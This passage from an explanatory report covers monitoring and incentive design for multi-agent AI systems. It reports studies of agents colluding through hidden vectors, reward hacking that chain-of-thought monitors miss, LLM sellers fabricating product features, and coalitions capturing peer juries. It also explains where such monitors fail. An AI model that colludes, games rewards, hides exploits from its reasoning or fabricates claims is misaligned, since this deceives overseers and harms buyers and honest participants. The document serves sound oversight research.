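An exchange moves to the next check only if it scores higher than about 95 percent of normal exchanges, so an odd but harmless vector should stop at the second check.

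| Evidence used | AUROC, one model family | AUROC, mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All three checks in order | 0.993 | 0.854 |
| Unusual vector only | 0.758 | 0.628 |
| Effect on bids only | 0.814 | 0.734 |
| Unfamiliar features only | 0.781 | 0.629 |

Mixed pairs are harder because different models represent information differently, so the system has to translate one model's vectors for the other. The three translation methods tested gave almost the same results.

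These results come from small models, with 0.6 billion to about 7 billion parameters, and from an attack the researchers constructed. They searched for a vector that made the lowest bid more likely, and told the receiving agent to infer its partner's strategic intent from the vector. The experiment doesn't show that agents would invent such a code themselves.

The main scores also combine collusion through vectors with collusion through public text, which an ordinary transcript monitor might catch. A separate test with 25 to 100 bidders counted only collusion through vectors, and the monitor scored between 0.917 and 1.000. But each score rests on at most 12 collusive exchanges, and one rests on only two. The second check also requires a matched run, so only an operator that can rerun the agents can use it.

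A monitor can score highly even when the collusion does little damage. With Vicuna-7B, the monitor's AUROC was 0.994, although the cartel reduced the seller's revenue by only 0.6 credits. With the other three models, revenue fell by 11 to 12 credits.

### Reasoning about rewards

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so monitors can also search it for plans to cheat a grader. These plans are sometimes explicit.

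In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. They collected 331 computer tasks with checks that an agent could pass without doing the work, and told three models to look for ways to do so. GPT-5.4 then scored 3,632 successful exploits and 2,352 honest solutions for suspiciousness.

| What the judge saw | AUROC | Exploits caught, with 5% false alarms |
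|---|---|---|
| Actions and full reasoning | 0.97 | 82% |
| Actions and reasoning, with mentions of cheating removed | 0.95 | 62% |
| Actions only | 0.92 | 44% |

The small drop in AUROC corresponds to a large drop in the number of exploits caught. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs contain an exploit. The judge catches 82 of them with the full reasoning but only 44 with actions alone, while wrongly flagging 495 honest runs in both cases.

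The first row probably overstates how well a monitor would do in practice. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) notes that the agents' reasoning still refers to the instruction to look for exploits, which makes hacking easier to spot. The paper also tested a cheaper detector trained on transcripts with reasoning, and its AUROC fell to 0.62 when the reasoning was removed. This detector relied heavily on the reasoning, but actions can also contain considerable evidence, since GPT-5.4 scored 0.92 on actions alone.

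Reasoning is much less revealing when training has taught the model to exploit the reward. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models on tasks where the reward contradicted the instructions. A monitor read the instructions and the model's reasoning, but not its answer. On average, it flagged only 18 percent of the answers that exploited the reward.

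| Task | What the reward favored | Answers that exploited it | Monitor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% | 0.21 |
| Judge two equally good responses | Preferring Gemini's to Claude's | 98% | 0.02 |
| Write code that passes every test | Passing some tests but not all | 62% | 0.16 |

The figures are averages over the three models. The monitor's score measures how well it both catches exploits and avoids flagging honest work, and a perfect score is 1.

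On the first task, some answers were three times the word limit, even though the models' reasoning was mostly about staying within it. A word-counting program would have caught every one. The models weren't necessarily hiding anything. Yan and Hewitt's explanation is that a model reasons mainly about its prompt, while training changes its answers to suit the reward.

As a remedy, the researchers added a description of the reward to the prompt. A language model wrote the description of what the reward seemed to favor after studying answers from training and the rewards those answers received. Models trained with this description were more open about what they were doing. One wrote, "We need to produce buggy solution." The monitor's score rose by 0.24 or 0.42, depending on the measure. Training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can instead make that reasoning less informative.

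Another approach measures how early in its reasoning a model can give the rewarded answer, regardless of what the reasoning contains. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) cuts a model's reasoning off at various points and makes it answer immediately. If an honest solution takes 1,000 words of reasoning but the model can already give the rewarded answer after 100, it may have found a shortcut, such as an answer hidden in the problem's ID number. The paper reports detection gains of more than 65 percent on mathematics problems and more than 30 percent on coding, compared with a large model that read the reasoning. A model may also answer early because the problem is easy for it, so the operator needs honest runs on similar problems for comparison.

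Activations may give an earlier warning. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a monitor that reads a model's last four layers while the model is still writing its reasoning. This could let an operator stop the model before it acts.

### When the evidence disagrees

A harmful outcome should prompt an investigation even if the agents' messages and reasoning look innocent. Yan and Hewitt's monitor failed to flag most of the exploits because the reasoning sounded obedient. The investigator should check the reward and the rules before accusing the agents, since a badly written reward can produce the same conduct even if the agents planned nothing.

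Collusive messages are also worth investigating when no harm follows, but the urgency depends on what the agents control. If two agents plan to mislead a colleague about who tests some code but don't go through with it, the operator can probably wait for a second incident before investigating, unless one of the agents also allocates a hospital's supplies.

A suspicious internal signal alone is the weakest basis for an accusation, because it doesn't show what the agents were planning, if anything. But the operator can use it to choose which cases to rerun. If the agents exchange vectors, for example, the operator can rerun the auction with the suspicious vector blocked. If the bids rise, the vector was holding them down. If they stay low, something else is keeping them low, perhaps the agents' instructions, a code hidden in their public messages or a model they share.

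## Audits, penalties and the monitoring of monitors

Rerunning a suspicious auction costs money, and a false accusation can drive away an honest participant. The operator's response to an alarm also affects how agents behave beforehand, since an agent that expects no consequences has no reason to avoid triggering the alarm. A designer therefore has to choose checks and penalties along with the mechanism's other rules.

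### The deterrence condition

Suppose an agent can earn 10 more by gaming than by honest work. The operator catches gaming 20 percent of the time, takes back the 10 and charges a penalty of *F*. The agent gets away with it 80 percent of the time, so on average gaming gains it

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × *F*.

This is negative when *F* exceeds 40. In general, if gaming gains *g* and the operator catches it with probability *p*, the penalty has to satisfy

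*F* > *g*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

| Chance of catching gaming | Penalty needed to deter a gain of 10 |
|---|---|
| 50% | More than 10 |
| 20% | More than 40 |
| 5% | More than 190 |
| 1% | More than 990 |

If the operator lets the agent keep its gain, the penalty at 20 percent has to exceed 50 instead of 40.

If the operator sometimes penalizes honest agents by mistake, honest work has a lower expected profit, so the penalty has to be larger. With mistakes 5 percent of the time, it has to exceed 8/(0.20 − 0.05), or about 53. Kim and colleagues prove that, in general, the penalty has to exceed the extra profit from gaming divided by the extra chance of a penalty. If gaming and honest work are equally likely to lead to a penalty, no penalty is large enough to deter gaming.

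Large penalties can also discourage useful behavior. Suppose two hospitals in a joint training project could each gain 1 by pooling data, which would also improve the model. Pooling would make their updates look alike, raising their chance of a penalty for collusion by 10 percentage points. Any penalty above 10 would stop them from pooling, but the operator needs a penalty of 53 to deter gaming. Kim and colleagues state that the penalty needed to deter gaming never exceeds the one at which all useful cooperation stops, but their proof doesn't establish this, and the two hospitals are a counterexample. In such a case the operator needs a more accurate detector, because no penalty can deter gaming and still allow useful cooperation.

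In Kim and colleagues' simulations, making penalties five times as strong reduced the fraction of welfare lost to gaming only from about 0.67 to 0.64 and hardly changed participation.

### When penalties don't reach the agent

Limited liability weakens penalties because an agent can't lose more than it has. If its only asset is a deposit of 15, a penalty of 40 takes only 15. If gaming earns 10 when undetected and the operator catches 20 percent of it, the agent still gains 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5 on average. The operator would have to catch more than 40 percent of gaming to deter it.

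**Fresh identities.** A ban costs an agent's owner only as much as replacing the account. If a new account costs 2 and works just as well, the operator has to catch more than 83 percent of gaming. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes rules for AI agents that jointly maintain a knowledge base. Under its rules, newcomers have very little voting weight and can't review others' work until they have built up a record. This makes a ban a harsher penalty, but honest newcomers have to wait too.

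Many agents remember nothing from one task to the next, so an agent may not know that it has ever received a penalty. Johnson concludes that the system itself has to enforce sanctions by restricting what the agent can access. These restrictions work even if the agent has forgotten the reason for them, though they prevent gaming rather than deter it.

A fine may still deter the agent's owner, who can rewrite its instructions or switch to another model. A developer can also include penalties in the reward during training, which changes the model even if it doesn't remember being penalized. But if the penalty depends on detection, training may teach the model to avoid detection rather than to stop gaming the mechanism.

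### Most alarms can be false

If 10 of 1,000 agents are gaming, a detector that catches 90 percent of gaming agents and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest ones will, on average, flag 9 gaming agents and about 50 honest ones.

| | Gaming agents | Honest agents |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10 | 990 |
| Flagged by one check | 9 | About 50 |
| Flagged by two independent checks | About 8 | 2 or 3 |

Only about 15 percent of the agents flagged by the first check are guilty. If a second check is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, about 77 percent of the agents flagged by both are guilty. But if both checks use the same language model, they may make the same mistakes, and the second could flag the same 50 honest agents as the first.

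An alarm's reliability also depends on how common gaming is. If 200 of the 1,000 agents were gaming, the first check would flag 180 guilty agents and 40 innocent ones, so about 82 percent of its alarms would be correct. An operator that deters most gaming should therefore expect a larger share of its alarms to be false, even though the detector hasn't changed.

If the operator runs the check every round and mistakes are independent, 64 percent of honest agents will set off at least one false alarm within 20 rounds, so banning agents at the first alarm would remove most of the honest ones.

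A fine does less harm to agents penalized by mistake. This detector catches so much gaming that a fine of just over 1.2 would deter an agent that could gain 10 by gaming, provided the operator also takes back the gain. The 50 innocent agents would lose little, and the operator could refund any it later cleared.

### Random checks and hidden tests

Few operators have the resources to check everything. If an audit detects gaming 80 percent of the time, auditing a random quarter of all work gives the 20 percent chance of detection in the first example. The agents must not be able to predict which work the operator will audit, or they can game the rest safely.

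Hidden tests use the same idea. In the earlier hospital example, one hospital trained on the public test, which raised its score there by 6 points but lowered accuracy on future patients by 3. Suppose the operator adds a hidden test made up of scans like those of future patients. The hospital's overall score then changes by

6*ρ* − 3(1 − *ρ*),

where *ρ* is the weight of the public test. With equal weights, cheating still raises the score by 1.5 points. With a third of the weight on the public test it gains nothing, and with a fifth it lowers the score by 1.2.

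Kim and colleagues prove that moving weight from public to hidden tests never makes a metric easier to manipulate if participants can raise their hidden scores only by improving welfare. That condition becomes harder to meet as the operator reuses a test, because participants learn something about its contents from every published score. Kim and colleagues suggest publishing broad bands instead of exact scores, delaying results, or showing each participant only its own score. Hidden tests may also deter participants. In the simulations where a lower public weight made the price of gaming worse, participation fell from about 0.67 to 0.60.

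### Choosing whom to audit

An operator that has some idea of where the risks are can do better than auditing at random. Kim and colleagues propose that an operator that can run *B* audits choose them one at a time, each time picking the one that would further reduce gaming the most, given those already chosen.

Suppose eight agents may be gaming, and auditing a software supplier would expose any gaming by the agents that use its tools. The operator can carry out at most two audits.

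| Supplier | Agents that an audit would cover |
|---|---|
| P | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Q | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| R | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |

Under the rule, the operator picks R first because R covers five agents. The operator then picks Q, which adds two more (7 and 8), while P would add only one. This covers seven agents, although P and Q together would have covered all eight.

The rule always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible result. Each choice closes at least 1/*B* of the remaining gap between the current result and the best one, so after *B* choices the gap is at most (1 − 1/*B*)^*B* of its original size, which is always less than 1/e, or about 37 percent. With two audits, the guarantee is 75 percent, and in the example the rule achieved 88 percent.

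The guarantee requires diminishing returns, meaning that an extra audit never adds more to a large set of audits than to a smaller one within it. This holds for the suppliers, but it can fail badly for collusion. Suppose an operator can make two audits, and two bidders are coordinating in a way that shows only when an auditor compares their records. Stopping them would save 100, but auditing either one alone saves nothing. If auditing each of two other participants would save 1, the rule chooses those two and saves 2 instead of 100. An operator worried about collusion therefore has to treat suspicious pairs or groups as single items to audit.

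The operator also has to estimate what each audit would achieve. Those estimates are based partly on past cases, so they may miss new kinds of gaming. A participant that knows it ranks low can also expect not to be audited. Choosing some audits at random helps with both problems.

### A penalty for dishonest sellers

The deterrence condition assumes that agents respond to penalties. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, tested this assumption in simulated online markets built from real product catalogs, where language models wrote the sellers' listings. Each seller knew some of a product's true features, saw its rivals' listings, and could invent features to attract buyers. The researchers measured fabrication as the share of added features that were false.

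Under competitive pressure, the four models, including Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1-mini, fabricated 63 to 80 percent of the features they added, even when instructed to be honest.

The simulated platform couldn't check the listings and saw only complaints, some of them mistaken. It lowered a seller's reputation, and with it the seller's sales, by

*c* × (1 + *λ* × reputation) × max(0, complaint rate − *τ*).

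Here *c* sets the overall strength of the penalty. The threshold *τ* was 7.5 percent, 1.5 times the rate at which satisfied buyers complained by mistake, so an honest seller normally received no penalty. Reputation runs from 0 to 1, and *λ* was about 3.6, so for the same complaint rate, a top-rated seller's penalty was 4.6 times that of a seller with no reputation. Yang and colleagues reason that buyers are less likely to question a trusted seller's claims, so each complaint about a trusted seller should count for more.

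Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91 percent under a flat penalty and 96 percent under three standard reputation systems. But the penalty alone hardly changed what the dishonest sellers wrote.

| What the seller received | Effect on fabrication |
|---|---|
| A generic note to reflect, no penalty | Almost none |
| The penalty and the generic note | Almost none |
| The penalty and a note about its reputation and sales, kept in memory | Fell by 0.17 to 0.62, depending on the model |

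The note in the last row appeared only after a seller's reputation had fallen. It told the seller to reconsider whatever might have hurt its sales, without mentioning honesty. When the seller didn't keep the note in memory, it started lying again as soon as its reputation recovered. Explaining the link between fabrication, reputation and sales in the prompt every round also worked poorly, and fabrication stayed near 0.5.

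Yang and colleagues conclude that the sellers became honest out of self-interest, but the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the penalty from that of the note, because no group received the same note at the same times without a penalty. They also report that when the note appeared every round, sellers became honest even if they lost nothing by lying. The note's wording may therefore explain much of the change.

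A platform also can't count on sellers to install such a note. If they don't, the penalty may not deter lying, but it still limits the harm to buyers because a seller with a poor reputation reaches fewer of them.

The threshold *τ* leaves some room for lies. A perfectly calculating seller could keep its complaints just below *τ* and mislead about 2.3 percent of buyers, or 12.5 percent if mistaken complaints were four times as common. Models told to exploit the threshold lied too much and lost their reputations, but they misled 24 to 35 percent of buyers, more than the calculating seller would. The study didn't cover collusion among sellers, such as filing false complaints against a rival.

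### Reputation, contracts, courts and mediation

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared several ways to keep agents honest in a market. Each of the 18 agents, all running DeepSeek-V3, produced one of three goods and needed the other two. Making a unit lowered an agent's payoff by 1 and consuming a needed unit raised it by 3, so everyone could gain from trade. But an agent could accept a partner's goods and deliver nothing in return.

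The agents could always talk to each other. The researchers tested talk alone and then added one of seven mechanisms, including:

- a public reputation score, which combined 90 percent of the old score with 10 percent for the latest trade;
- binding contracts, with a penalty of 6 for breaking one;
- sanctions that agents had to pay to impose on others;
- a court where agents could file complaints;
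- mediation, in which the simulation's software carried out a trade for agents that handed it over.

Each condition ran for 200 rounds, while the researchers added up to 16 disruptive agents that followed fixed scripts. Mediation performed best.

A mediator that carries out both sides of a trade gives neither partner a chance to cheat, so it doesn't have to detect or punish anyone. Reputation is weaker protection because an agent's score falls only after the damage is done. Under Ng and Shen's formula, an agent with a perfect score that cheats once drops only to 0.9, and one that cheats in every tenth trade keeps an average score of about 0.9.

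The researchers then used a language model to run the disruptive agents and tried six versions of its instructions. The most damaging version reduced the honest agents' gains by 13.3 percent, but trade never collapsed. The researchers tried these attacks only on mediation, so the result doesn't show how well the other mechanisms would have resisted them. The mediator was also part of the simulation and always honest.

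### Sanctions in a simulated town

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, studied punishment and dishonest enforcement in a simulated town whose residents all ran on the Grok language model. Residents could work, talk, vote, punch, steal and set fire to buildings. The researchers chose Grok because, in an earlier simulation by the company Emergence AI, all ten residents of a Grok town had died within four days.

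In some of the 79 runs, software blocked criminal actions before they took effect. Under the strictest rules, no crimes occurred, and the software blocked 341 attempts across 18 runs. In other runs, residents could commit crimes, and victims could report them and have the offender sanctioned.

A signed record of every action raised the share of reports that were confirmed to 92 percent, from 42 percent when the only evidence came from witnesses. Crime was lower with the record in four of five matched pairs of runs. But sanctions had no observable effect on the agents that received them. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time, and offenders later targeted the agents that had reported them.

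One resident, an agent whose prompt encouraged it to offend, received 54 of the 57 sanctions in the main test and committed at least 86 percent of the crimes. This shows that sanctions didn't override one agent's instructions, but it is weak evidence about agents in general. A business that instructs its agent to maximize sales may create a similar problem if those instructions don't mention penalties.

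Disapproval from other agents might work where formal sanctions don't, since language models learn from human writing. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether such disapproval changes an agent's later conduct.

### Who guards the guardians?

Rules need someone to enforce them, and enforcers have interests of their own. A validator may approve work without checking it, and an auctioneer may place shill bids. Leonid Hurwicz, who introduced incentive compatibility, addressed this problem in his 2007 Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*

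Harsh penalties can make this problem worse. In the first example, an agent caught gaming loses its gain of 10 and pays a penalty of just over 40, so it would pay a monitor up to about 50 to keep quiet. Suppose a second monitor reviews a tenth of the first one's decisions, detects any bribe and takes it back. To deter a bribe of 50, the first monitor's penalty has to exceed 50 × 0.9/0.1 = 450. The second monitor could then demand an even larger bribe, and so on. Catching gaming more often reduces the penalties needed, which reduces the bribes.

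Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested what happens when the enforcer cheats. They divided the town's residents among three organizations and let one of them host the system that checked actions and judged reports. An honest host prevented all crime. A dishonest host let its own agents commit 71 crimes, rejected all 42 complaints against them, and upheld all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents.

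The other residents kept filing reports that had no effect, and none proposed removing an agent of the dishonest organization, although the rules allowed it. Operators therefore can't assume that AI participants will notice a corrupt enforcer and leave or resist, as people might.

The researchers then replaced the host with a shared record that every organization checked for itself. The same attempts to cheat produced no crimes and no false convictions in ten runs. This design avoids an endless chain of monitors because each participant can verify the result without trusting anyone else. However, the agents had no means of attacking the record, and the researchers had helped design the system they were testing.

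A shared record also works only when software can decide whether a rule was broken. It can establish that an agent took an item without permission, but someone still has to judge whether a sales message was misleading. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly while nobody can settle disputes between them. He would rather divide powers among several institutions, as markets do, so that a person harmed by one can turn to another.

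### Juries of AI agents

Participants can also monitor each other. Google DeepMind's *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, posted on December 4, 2026, tested this with 100 agents working on 71 mathematical conjectures, according to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026). The agents, mostly versions of Gemini 4, added proofs to a shared library, and juries of agents could impose sanctions. The study included more than 200 simulations under 37 conditions.

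Without governance, 44 to 50 percent of the proofs were fraudulent. With it, the agents retracted every fraudulent proof, expelled every offender and sanctioned no honest agent. Nobody had specifically told the agents to monitor each other. The conjectures were written in Lean, a language that lets software check whether a proof is valid, so jurors had much better evidence available than they would when judging an essay or a business plan.

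The system failed when about half of the agents formed a dishonest coalition, which took over the juries and used them to expel honest agents. Half is the critical share if the operator draws jurors at random, a majority decides, and coalition members always vote together.

| Coalition's share of agents | Chance of controlling a jury of 5 | Chance of controlling a jury of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 5% |
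| 40% | 32% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% | 79% |

Larger juries protect honest agents as long as honest agents are in the majority, and hurt them once they aren't. The coalition's control also grows over time as it expels honest agents. If it has 50 of 100 agents and expels ten honest ones, it has 56 percent of those that remain. One owner may run all 50 of the coalition's agents, so half of the agents need not mean half of the owners.

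EconoTimes reports that independent juries and designated "police" juries resisted these takeovers better than ordinary peer juries. But they give a smaller group more power, so the operator has to make sure that group stays honest.

Juries can also fail without a coalition. If each of five jurors is right 80 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94 percent of the time. If all five run on the same model and make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80 percent of the time. Johnson warns about shared mistakes and recommends having jurors commit to their votes before seeing anyone else's. In a simulation of 100 agents with preset behaviors, committing votes first improved the precision of the group's decisions by more than 8 percentage points, the largest effect of any part of the system. It stops jurors from copying each other, but it can't remove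 mistakes that they share from training.

Agents may also be reluctant to punish each other. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), agents sharing a simulated fishery wrote and voted on their own laws. When there wasn't enough fish for everyone, they often drafted laws to remove members and then voted them down. The same law passed 8 percent of the time when a preview named the agent it would remove at once, and 55 percent of the time when the removal would happen only in a future crisis. The agents facing removal had done nothing wrong, so jurors may be less lenient toward an agent that cheated. Still, agents may find it easier to agree on penalties before anyone has broken the rules.

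Finally, agents may leave the checking to others, since the agent that checks does all the work but gets only a share of the benefit. DeepMind's agents avoided this, perhaps because they could check proofs by computer and had a formal way to act on what they found. When work is harder to check, an operator has more reason to make a particular agent responsible for checking it, and to audit that agent too.
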